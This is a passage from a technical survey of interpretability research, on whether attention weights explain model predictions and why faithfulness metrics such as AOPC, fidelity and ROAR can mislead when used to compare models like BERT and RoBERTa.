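Kobayashi and colleagues found the same mismatch in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found very high weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The separator's values were short, and they tended to be shorter when its weight was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter values than rare ones, while its attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. The mismatch is therefore worst for separators and punctuation. In an average head, value lengths typically differed from the mean by about 22%, so weights are a rough guide to contributions for many other words.

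Current language models show a similar pattern, known as an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, although it carries little information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why this weight has so little effect. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when the head has no useful information to contribute. If a weight of 0.95 falls on a value vector of length 0.1 and the remaining 0.05 on value vectors of length 2, the head's output can be no longer than 0.095 + 0.1 = 0.195, and the vector it updates hardly changes.

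A reader also has to decide which weights to look at. The version of BERT in these tests has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, so a passage of 122 tokens produces about 2.1 million weights. Above the first layer, the vector at "dull" contains information from other words, so a high weight on that position is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

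Residual connections let information bypass attention, because the layer adds the original vector to the heads' output. If the original vector for "film" was (4, 3), then "a" and "dull" together contribute a vector of length 1.18, while "film" contributes one of length 5.05. "A" and "dull" therefore account for 1.18/(1.18 + 5.05), or 19%, although they had 91% of the attention weight.

BERT behaves much like this example. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of each updated vector came from other positions. They estimated 97.1% from attention weights alone. The estimate fell to 85.2% when they included the lengths of the value vectors, and to 18.8% when they also included the residual connection and the rescaling step that follows it.

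Next, each layer passes every vector through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. This network can amplify or erase what attention added, and the 18.8% figure does not account for this effect.

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the weights back to the input words. It averages each layer's weight matrix $A_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

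$$\text{rollout}=\big(\tfrac12A_L+\tfrac12I\big)\cdots\big(\tfrac12A_2+\tfrac12I\big)\big(\tfrac12A_1+\tfrac12I\big)$$

Rollout gives one score per input word, but it fixes the residual connection's share at half. In BERT, this implies that 48.6% of each vector comes from other positions, which is much more than 18.8%. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

### Which kind of transparency is missing

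Transformers lack simulatability and algorithmic transparency, but whether they are decomposable is less obvious. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argues that attention makes them partly decomposable, because a person can understand attention as a weighting of the network's internal vectors.

That is correct for a single head. But an attention weight is only a step in the calculation, whereas $w_ix_i$ in logistic regression is also a feature's exact contribution to the log-odds. No simple rule converts a transformer's attention weights into each word's contribution to the output, so the model is not decomposable with respect to its input words.

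### The 2019 dispute

The best-known experiments on attention as explanation did not use transformers. Most used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. A single attention layer then averages the states from all positions, and a classifier uses the average.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks of this kind on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, to compare the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting that word. For IMDb film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For classifying posts as being about hockey or baseball, the correlation with gradients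 was only about 0.1. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention, the correlations with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

They also changed the weights of trained LSTMs directly. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. They then searched for adversarial weights $\tilde\alpha$, as different as possible from the originals $\alpha$, that left the prediction almost unchanged:

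$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights and cannot exceed about 0.69. In many examples, the JSD between the original and adversarial weights was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the model predicted a 0.01 probability of a positive review in both cases. Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

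Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a different test on recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which combine each word with its close neighbours. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent networks that applied attention to sentences, zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in at least 84% of the documents in each of four datasets, neither changed the predicted class.

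They then removed items in order until the class changed. In all 16 networks with recurrent or convolutional layers, ordering by gradient was at least 1.6 times as likely to need fewer removals as ordering by attention was. In networks without such layers, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with experiments on LSTMs. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and, for each text separately, had chosen new weights that no trained model had produced. They also argued that another explanation does not make the original one false.

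Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, the F1-score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets as poor tests of attention. On diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained a complete adversarial network to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. The network could do this, but its weights could not differ as much as those in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions more.

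Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and measured how well it learned the task. The table gives its F1-scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
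| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on IMDb, but its attention weights made the simple network perform worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter, but they caution against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation.

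### What the tests took for granted

Jain and Wallace's low correlations count against attention only if gradients and single deletions measure importance correctly, because a low correlation doesn't show which of two measures is wrong. Jain and Wallace themselves say that neither gradients nor single deletions are ground truth. Single deletions can also miss redundant evidence, as they did with decision trees.

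The high correlation in the simpler network is also less informative than it looks. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If each internal vector $h_t$ depends on only one word $x_t$, and the classifier's score is $s=\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_th_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}=\alpha_t\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so the two are likely to correlate. In an LSTM, each word affects many internal vectors, and the gradient mixes many weights.

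Shuffling the attention weights is better evidence because it needs no second measure of importance. Suppose an LSTM has spread a review's negative signal across three internal vectors, so that each alone would give log-odds of about −4. Any set of weights then gives about −4, so a high weight on one word does not show that the prediction depended on that word. This supports Jain and Wallace's warning about LSTMs.

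The adversarial search is weaker, partly because it measures changes in probability. When the original output is 0.01, any output from 0 to 0.02 counts as the same prediction, whether the log-odds are −3.9 or −10. New attention weights could therefore change the log-odds a great deal while the prediction still counts as the same.

Serrano and Smith assumed that if a ranking is good, removing only a few of the top-ranked items will change the predicted class. This is a deletion-based metric applied inside the network, and like other such metrics, it handles redundancy poorly. If five sentences each show that a question is about sport, all five must be removed before the class changes, even if the ranking is correct. Their comparison with gradients is more convincing because it shows that following gradient rankings often changed the class with fewer removals than following attention rankings.

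Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests have the opposite weakness, because attention weights can contain information that helps a second network learn a task even if the first network did not rely on them in the same way. Their adversarial LSTM is also a different model from the original. Two LSTMs can make the same predictions with different attention, just as two decision trees can compute the same function along different paths, and this alone does not make either set of weights unfaithful.

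The dispute therefore did not settle whether attention explains predictions, even for LSTMs. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

### The same question for transformers

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) argues mathematically that when a text is long compared with the size of a head's vectors, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, if the values for three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 2. The paper proposes "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output.

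In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reply that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They compute their own version, "efficient attention", and report that it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. The two papers disagree about whether attention can explain predictions, but both first remove parts of the raw weights, so neither supports just highlighting the words with the highest weights.

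In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested raw attention weights as explanations in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest weights and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

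They either deleted the tokens outside the explanation or replaced them with tokens from other texts. In their example, the input is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so the selection preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. With the other words replaced, the score is 0.61, and the selection preserves 39%.

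Testing an explanation by deleting words rather than replacing them can change whether attention or gradients scores higher. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while gradients scored about 83% to 84% with both. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored about 77% with both, which is stronger evidence that the attention weights identified useful words.

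The results also weaken the case for using gradients as a standard. When tested by deletion, explanations did worse than chance in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. The gradients often gave the highest rank to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. The finding shows why disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention, although these models are not the LSTMs of 2019.

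The win rate of attention weights also depends on how the prompt is worded. On short film reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. Averaging over all heads may hide useful ones, since the average includes heads that put most of their weight on the first token.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a different problem in a pair of metrics that treat each attribution as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so an explanation with high scores throughout keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention weights, and got a better sufficiency result (0.132 against 0.052).

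Their correction raises every score to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. For example, taking the square roots of the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the expected share of words kept from 37% to 53% without changing the words' ranking.

They compared raw attention from the last layer with their own method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies a form of attention by the value vectors and by the gradient of the output. Grad-ELLM therefore accounts for the length of the value vectors and whether they point in a direction that affects the prediction. The table shows averages over five datasets for versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Higher is better for both metrics.

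| Attribution | Corrected sufficiency, two models | Corrected comprehensiveness, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |
| Raw attention | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 and 0.454 | 0.919 and 0.520 |

Raw attention beat random scores on sufficiency but roughly tied with them on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM's largest lead over raw attention, on one model, depends on a single question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and raw attention scored 1.574. Without BoolQ, raw attention would average 0.57 for that model and Grad-ELLM 0.55. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that combining attention with gradients makes it more faithful.

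The correction removes one bias, but the model still receives inputs with words blanked out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input and the model's training has prepared it for those changes. Most deletion tests of ordinary language models would fail the second condition, however good the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rely on different assumptions.

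### Images and multimodal models

Multimodal models combine different kinds of input, such as text and images. In cross-attention, the queries come from one kind of input and the values from another, so the weights connect words with parts of an image. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and January 2024 and found that attention was the most common basis for explanations. Most of this work examined attention within one kind of input, and less of it covered cross-attention or residual connections. The review also found that researchers mostly lacked a systematic way to evaluate the explanations.

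*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) shows how much the evaluation can matter for images. The researchers trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. They explained a vision transformer with attention rollout and the other three networks with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from gradients and the network's internal image features. They then blacked out regions of each image, starting with those the explanation ranked most important, and averaged the model's score as it fell. A lower average meant a better explanation. The average was 0.211 for rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525 for Grad-CAM.

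Despite rollout's lead, RISE was a better explanation method. It hides random parts of the image, needs no access to attention, and scored about 0.1 on all four networks. When Jia and colleagues blurred regions instead of blacking them out, the order of the networks reversed. A factory that chose a network by this score would therefore choose differently depending on whether it tested the heat maps with black patches or with blur.

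## Comparing BERT and RoBERTa by their faithfulness scores

Some studies of text classifiers judge models by scores that researchers designed to judge explanations. They apply one explanation method to two models, and if the explanations of one model score higher, they call that model more interpretable. A factory that chose a network by its heat-map scores would be using those scores in the same way.

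### From a higher score to a more interpretable model

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) compared the faithfulness scores of BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure. They trained both to classify reviews as positive or negative and used LIME to rank the words in 1,000 reviews from each dataset. They then calculated AOPC for the ten top-ranked words.

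| Classifier | IMDb film reviews | MR film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| BERT with back-translated training data | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |

RoBERTa was slightly more accurate than BERT on all three datasets, but its AOPC scores were close to zero. Yoo and Qi suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable.

The last row gives a reason to doubt that a low score means a model is hard to interpret. This classifier was also BERT, but its training data included extra reviews that had been machine-translated into German and back. On the MR reviews, it was about as accurate as ordinary BERT (85.6% against 85.4%), but its faithfulness score was 0.39 instead of 33.43. If a low score did mean a model was hard to interpret, adding translated reviews would have made BERT nearly as opaque as RoBERTa.

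AOPC can differ between two models even when both explanations are exact. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

When every feature is 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the true contributions. Deleting features in order, largest contribution first, produces cumulative drops in the output of $f_1$ of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. $f_2$ scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

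Interactions between features also change the score. In another example from Edin and colleagues, the best possible deletion order scores 0.6 if either feature in a pair is enough for the output, and 0.925 if the model needs both. They found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC across models, and suggest that some of those studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation.

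### Fidelity by iterative masking

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined the practice with a simpler measure. They masked the highest-ranked token in a text, ran the model again, and continued down the ranking until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is one minus the average share of tokens masked by that point:

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

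Here $K$ is the number of texts, $N_k$ is the number of tokens in text $k$, and $C_k$ is the number masked when the class changes. If the class never changes, $C_k=N_k$ and the text adds nothing to fidelity. For example, if one ten-token review changes class after two tokens are masked, another changes after five, and a third never changes, the masked shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Fidelity is then 1 − 1.7/3, or about 0.43.

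The experiment used 1,600 texts and eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. Crothers and colleagues ranked the tokens with integrated gradients, a method that combines the gradients at a series of steps between a blank input and the real one. Both models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because its main problems come from the faithfulness measure.

Each table cell gives the figure for BERT, then for RoBERTa. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

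| Dataset | Macro F1 | Fidelity (%) | Texts whose class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 91.0 and 92.0 | 49.1 and 45.5 | 35.0% and 35.5% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 and 90.7 | 30.4 and 11.8 | 9.0% and 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 and 83.0 | 10.3 and 5.0 | 88.0% and 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 and 74.6 | 67.8 and 72.2 | 5.5% and 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. With tokens ranked by integrated gradients, RoBERTa's predicted class never changed on 86% of the comments. Even if the ranking had put a single decisive token first in each of the remaining comments, RoBERTa's fidelity would have been just under 14. A different ranking could have exceeded that limit only by changing the predicted class of some of the 86%.

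RoBERTa's 11.8 is therefore close to its limit, while BERT's 30.4 is far below its limit of 91. Dividing fidelity by the share of comments that changed class gives the average for those comments, which reverses the order of the models, with 84 for RoBERTa and 33 for BERT. On Civil Comments, the same calculation gives 83 for RoBERTa and 86 for BERT, so nearly all of the gap between 5.0 and 10.3 comes from how often the class changed. These averages do not show which model is more interpretable either, because they cover different comments for each model.

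### What a model predicts when most words are missing

The gap in fidelity on the Wikipedia dataset may mostly reflect how each model classifies heavily masked comments. In this dataset, 90.84% of comments are not toxic, and BERT changed its answer on 91%. BERT may call a comment toxic once enough of it is masked, so that nearly every harmless comment eventually changes class. RoBERTa may call a heavily masked comment harmless, so that mainly the toxic ones change. Crothers and colleagues do not report the models' answers to fully masked comments, which would help test this explanation.

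RoBERTa's behaviour would also be better than BERT's. Removing words from a polite comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so a good classifier should keep its prediction. Crothers and colleagues argue that a low fidelity score on such data can be a sign of robustness.

They compare iterative masking to an adversarial attack, which makes a small change to a text so that a classifier gets it wrong. In one of their examples, BERT correctly labels a story about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" makes BERT label it business news, and so does masking "vote", although the story is still about world news. BERT scores better on the fidelity metric for changing its answer after losing one word, though a news agency would count this as an error.

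Yoo and Qi found that training on adversarial examples usually raised AOPC, which they took as a gain in interpretability. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on examples from four kinds of attack and found no consistent effect. On ordinary film review sentences, BERT's fidelity stayed between 45.4 and 49.9. On ordinary Civil Comments, RoBERTa's rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. A model with the same architecture and task is unlikely to have become 12 to 17 times as interpretable.

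They recommend calling the measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still consider such scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for comparing the interpretability of different models.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Even when removing words should change the class, the model may not respond sensibly. For example, Crothers and colleagues took a positive film review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" and replaced its words one at a time with an unknown-word placeholder, in the order given by integrated gradients.

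| Words masked so far | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% |

The ranking looks reasonable, because masking the first three words brings the probability to its lowest point. But the class never changes, so the example scores zero on fidelity. Deleting the words gives a similar result: the probability falls to 88.0%, then returns to about 95%.

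A loss of evidence does not easily explain the rise at the end, since "The" and "and" are not negative words. A more likely cause is that an input of five placeholders and the word "words" is out of distribution, like the textured images with black patches in the decision tree tests.

Crothers and colleagues looked for this effect in the models' internal vectors. They averaged the vectors in the second-to-last layer to get one vector per text, then compared the vectors of masked texts with the centre of the original dataset. The masked texts moved away from the centre on all four datasets. Film review sentences averaged 12 tokens, and masking just two tokens produced vectors far from those of real sentences. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens and moved less with each mask, but BERT's fidelity of 30.4 means the test masked an average of 69.6% of their tokens.

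On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's, which may help explain why its predicted class changed less often. However, a text with fewer words contains less information, so the vectors should move somewhat even in a model that handles missing words perfectly. The movement alone therefore does not prove that unfamiliar inputs caused the changes in class.

### Different starting points and untrained classifiers

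Comparing one BERT classifier with one RoBERTa classifier also assumes that each represents its architecture. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how much explanations depend on the random numbers used at the start of training in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used four text datasets and four pretrained networks (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each).

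For every combination, Zafar and colleagues trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting parameters of the layers added on top of the pretrained network. The two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. The researchers then compared the top quarter of tokens in the two explanations, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list. They repeated the comparison with an untrained classifier, which had the same pretrained network but random parameters in the added layers.

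| Explanation method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between trained and untrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input. For all three gradient-based methods, a trained classifier's explanations resembled those of an untrained classifier almost as much as they resembled those of its trained twin. For one film review that both trained classifiers classified as positive, the top quarters of words in the two explanations shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%.

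As with LSTMs that make the same predictions with different attention, low overlap between the twins' explanations does not prove that the explanations are unfaithful. But it does mean that a difference between BERT and RoBERTa could come from their initialisation. Crothers and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that fidelity varies with initialisation, but it measured the overlap between explanations and did not compare the twins' fidelity scores.

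Zafar and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is 100% minus the share of tokens they had to mask before the class changed. With Kernel SHAP, the ranking of the two models varied by dataset. BERT scored higher on IMDb reviews (90 against 81), RoBERTa scored higher on financial news (46 against 40), and the two tied at 85 on biographies.

Explanations of untrained classifiers also scored well. For BERT on film review sentences, Kernel SHAP had a fidelity of 74 on the untrained classifier, where random rankings scored 51, and 78 on the trained one, where they scored 39. An untrained classifier still computes a function of its input, so a faithful explanation of it should beat a random ranking, though Zafar and colleagues count the good score as a failure. The result is better seen as evidence that high fidelity does not mean a model has learned anything sensible.

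One untrained classifier always predicted the same class for IMDb reviews. Every explanation method, including Kernel SHAP, needed 99% or 100% of the tokens. A model that predicts the same class for every input is about as easy to understand as a model can be, yet its fidelity is close to zero.

### Removing features and retraining

The best-known fix for out-of-distribution inputs is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

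1. Train a network and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining matters by removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar.

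Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as uninformative features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

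On photographs, three common methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better under ROAR than random rankings or an edge-detection filter. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of an image did much better than random.

ROAR's drawback, as with the retraining test on tree ensembles, is that it measures a new model. If the new network learns to use background pixels that the original ignored, its accuracy may stay high even though the explanation was faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of dataset, explanation method and share of pixels removed.

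The shape of the removed region also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle, though neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring the heat maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model.

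Other repairs fill the gaps left by deletion instead of retraining the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes one called ROAD, whose developers showed that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the image's class. Basu and Chakraborty, who fill gaps in text with words from other texts, warn that the new words may preserve some of the signal, which would make explanations look less faithful than they are.

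### Fine-tuning with masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, change the training instead, so that masked texts fall within the model's training distribution. Models such as RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words during pretraining, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked. A deletion test may mask all of them, and fine-tuning for a particular task may remove the model's ability to handle masks.

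Madsen and colleagues' method leaves half of each training batch intact. For every text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. They tested this with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on artificial tasks.

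With every token masked, the only information left was the length of the text, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers did worse than this, which is stronger evidence of an out-of-distribution problem than the movement of internal vectors. Classifiers fine-tuned with masks reached the expected level.

A statistical test compared the internal values for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Masked texts were consistently within the normal range only for the classifiers fine-tuned with masks. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that they are familiar.

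The faithfulness test masks, in stages, the tokens that an explanation ranks as most important. After each stage, it recalculates the explanation and records the model's performance. It repeats this with random tokens and measures the area between the two performance curves. A positive area means the explanation finds important tokens better than chance. The table gives some results for film review sentences.

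| Explanation method | Area between the curves (%) |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 |
| Gradient | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 |

Signed methods have an advantage in this test because they distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it. The search in the last row scores high, as expected, because it directly optimises the metric.

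Unlike ROAR, this repair tests the same model that people will use. But it requires training the model in this way, so it cannot check a classifier already in use without altering it. Madsen and colleagues also developed the method only for masked language models, not for the generative models behind current chatbots.

"Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models" calls its models "inherently faithfulness measurable" and distinguishes this from being inherently interpretable. A person still cannot follow how RoBERTa reaches its output. The paper adds that the models become indirectly explainable because a program can search for the most faithful ranking with little computation, but even the best possible ranking is only a list of important words.

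### Correcting the outputs afterwards

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct a model's outputs for missingness bias without changing the model. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are missing. In their example, a network correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, though the tumour is still visible.

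They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete inputs:

$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share for masked inputs. If a model classifies half of the complete scans and all of the masked scans as healthy, the bias is log 2, or about 0.69.

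Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. It learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. With two classes, it learns only six numbers. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is masked, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

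MCal was tested on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 for text and XGBoost for tables. On chest X-rays, the bias was 0.170 for the original model, 0.027 after retraining on masked images and 0.009 with MCal. Retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal did not reduce accuracy, and LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain scan model had better sufficiency scores.

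However, a model can have low missingness bias and still handle masked inputs badly. A model that assigned masked scans to classes at random, in the right proportions, would have a bias of zero. The training target is also questionable when masking removes the real evidence. If the mask covers the tumour, the prediction should change, but MCal still learns to keep it the same.

Missingness bias can also conflict with fidelity. Suppose that on the Wikipedia comments, BERT labels every fully masked comment toxic and RoBERTa labels every one harmless, as the earlier figures suggest. If their predictions for complete comments match the true proportions, BERT's missingness bias is log(1/0.0916), or about 2.39, and RoBERTa's is log(1/0.9084), or about 0.10. RoBERTa therefore has much less missingness bias than BERT, even though its fidelity score is much worse. Correcting BERT's bias would make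 it keep its answer on more of the harmless comments after masking, so its fidelity would probably fall.

MCal takes little compute, but it needs the model's raw scores, which companies that offer models online do not always provide. The resulting explanations describe the corrected model, so they are useful only if people also use that model.

### Comparing models after normalisation

None of these repairs removes the problem in the two linear models, where exact explanations scored 0.75 and 0.9. Edin and colleagues address it by finding the best and worst scores that any ranking could get for the same model and text:

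$$\text{normalised AOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

For the linear models, the possible scores run from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.35 to 0.9, so both exact explanations now score 1. The limits also differ widely between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

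Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the words, which is possible only for very short texts. A search that keeps a few promising orders at each step gives a good approximation. With BERT, the search took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. For classifiers of news articles, it had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five.

Normalising the scores often changed which model scored higher but rarely changed which explanation method did best on a given model. In some cases, a gap between BERT and RoBERTa remained. For example, when classifiers trained on IMDb were tested on longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suspect that the way this RoBERTa classifier processes text fits less well with the assumptions of current explanation methods,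 such as that words contribute independently.

Normalised scores therefore show only how close a given method comes to the best possible masking order on each model. They still depend on how the models respond to masked texts, and the best order may score highest because the model behaves oddly on those texts. A fairer test would fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa with masks and then normalise the scores, but none of these studies did both. Even then, a higher score for BERT would show that the method ranks words better for BERT, not that a person can follow BERT's calculations more easily.

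## Neural networks built to explain themselves

The explanations of BERT and RoBERTa came from separate methods applied after training. Some neural networks instead produce an explanation as part of computing each output, and their developers often call them interpretable by design. In three common designs, one part of the network computes something a person can inspect, and another part uses it to make the prediction.

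| Design | What a person can read | What remains an ordinary deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | The predicted concepts, and their weights if the final layer is linear | The part that predicts the concepts |
| Prototype network | The stored examples, their similarity scores and their weights | The part that turns images into the vectors it compares |
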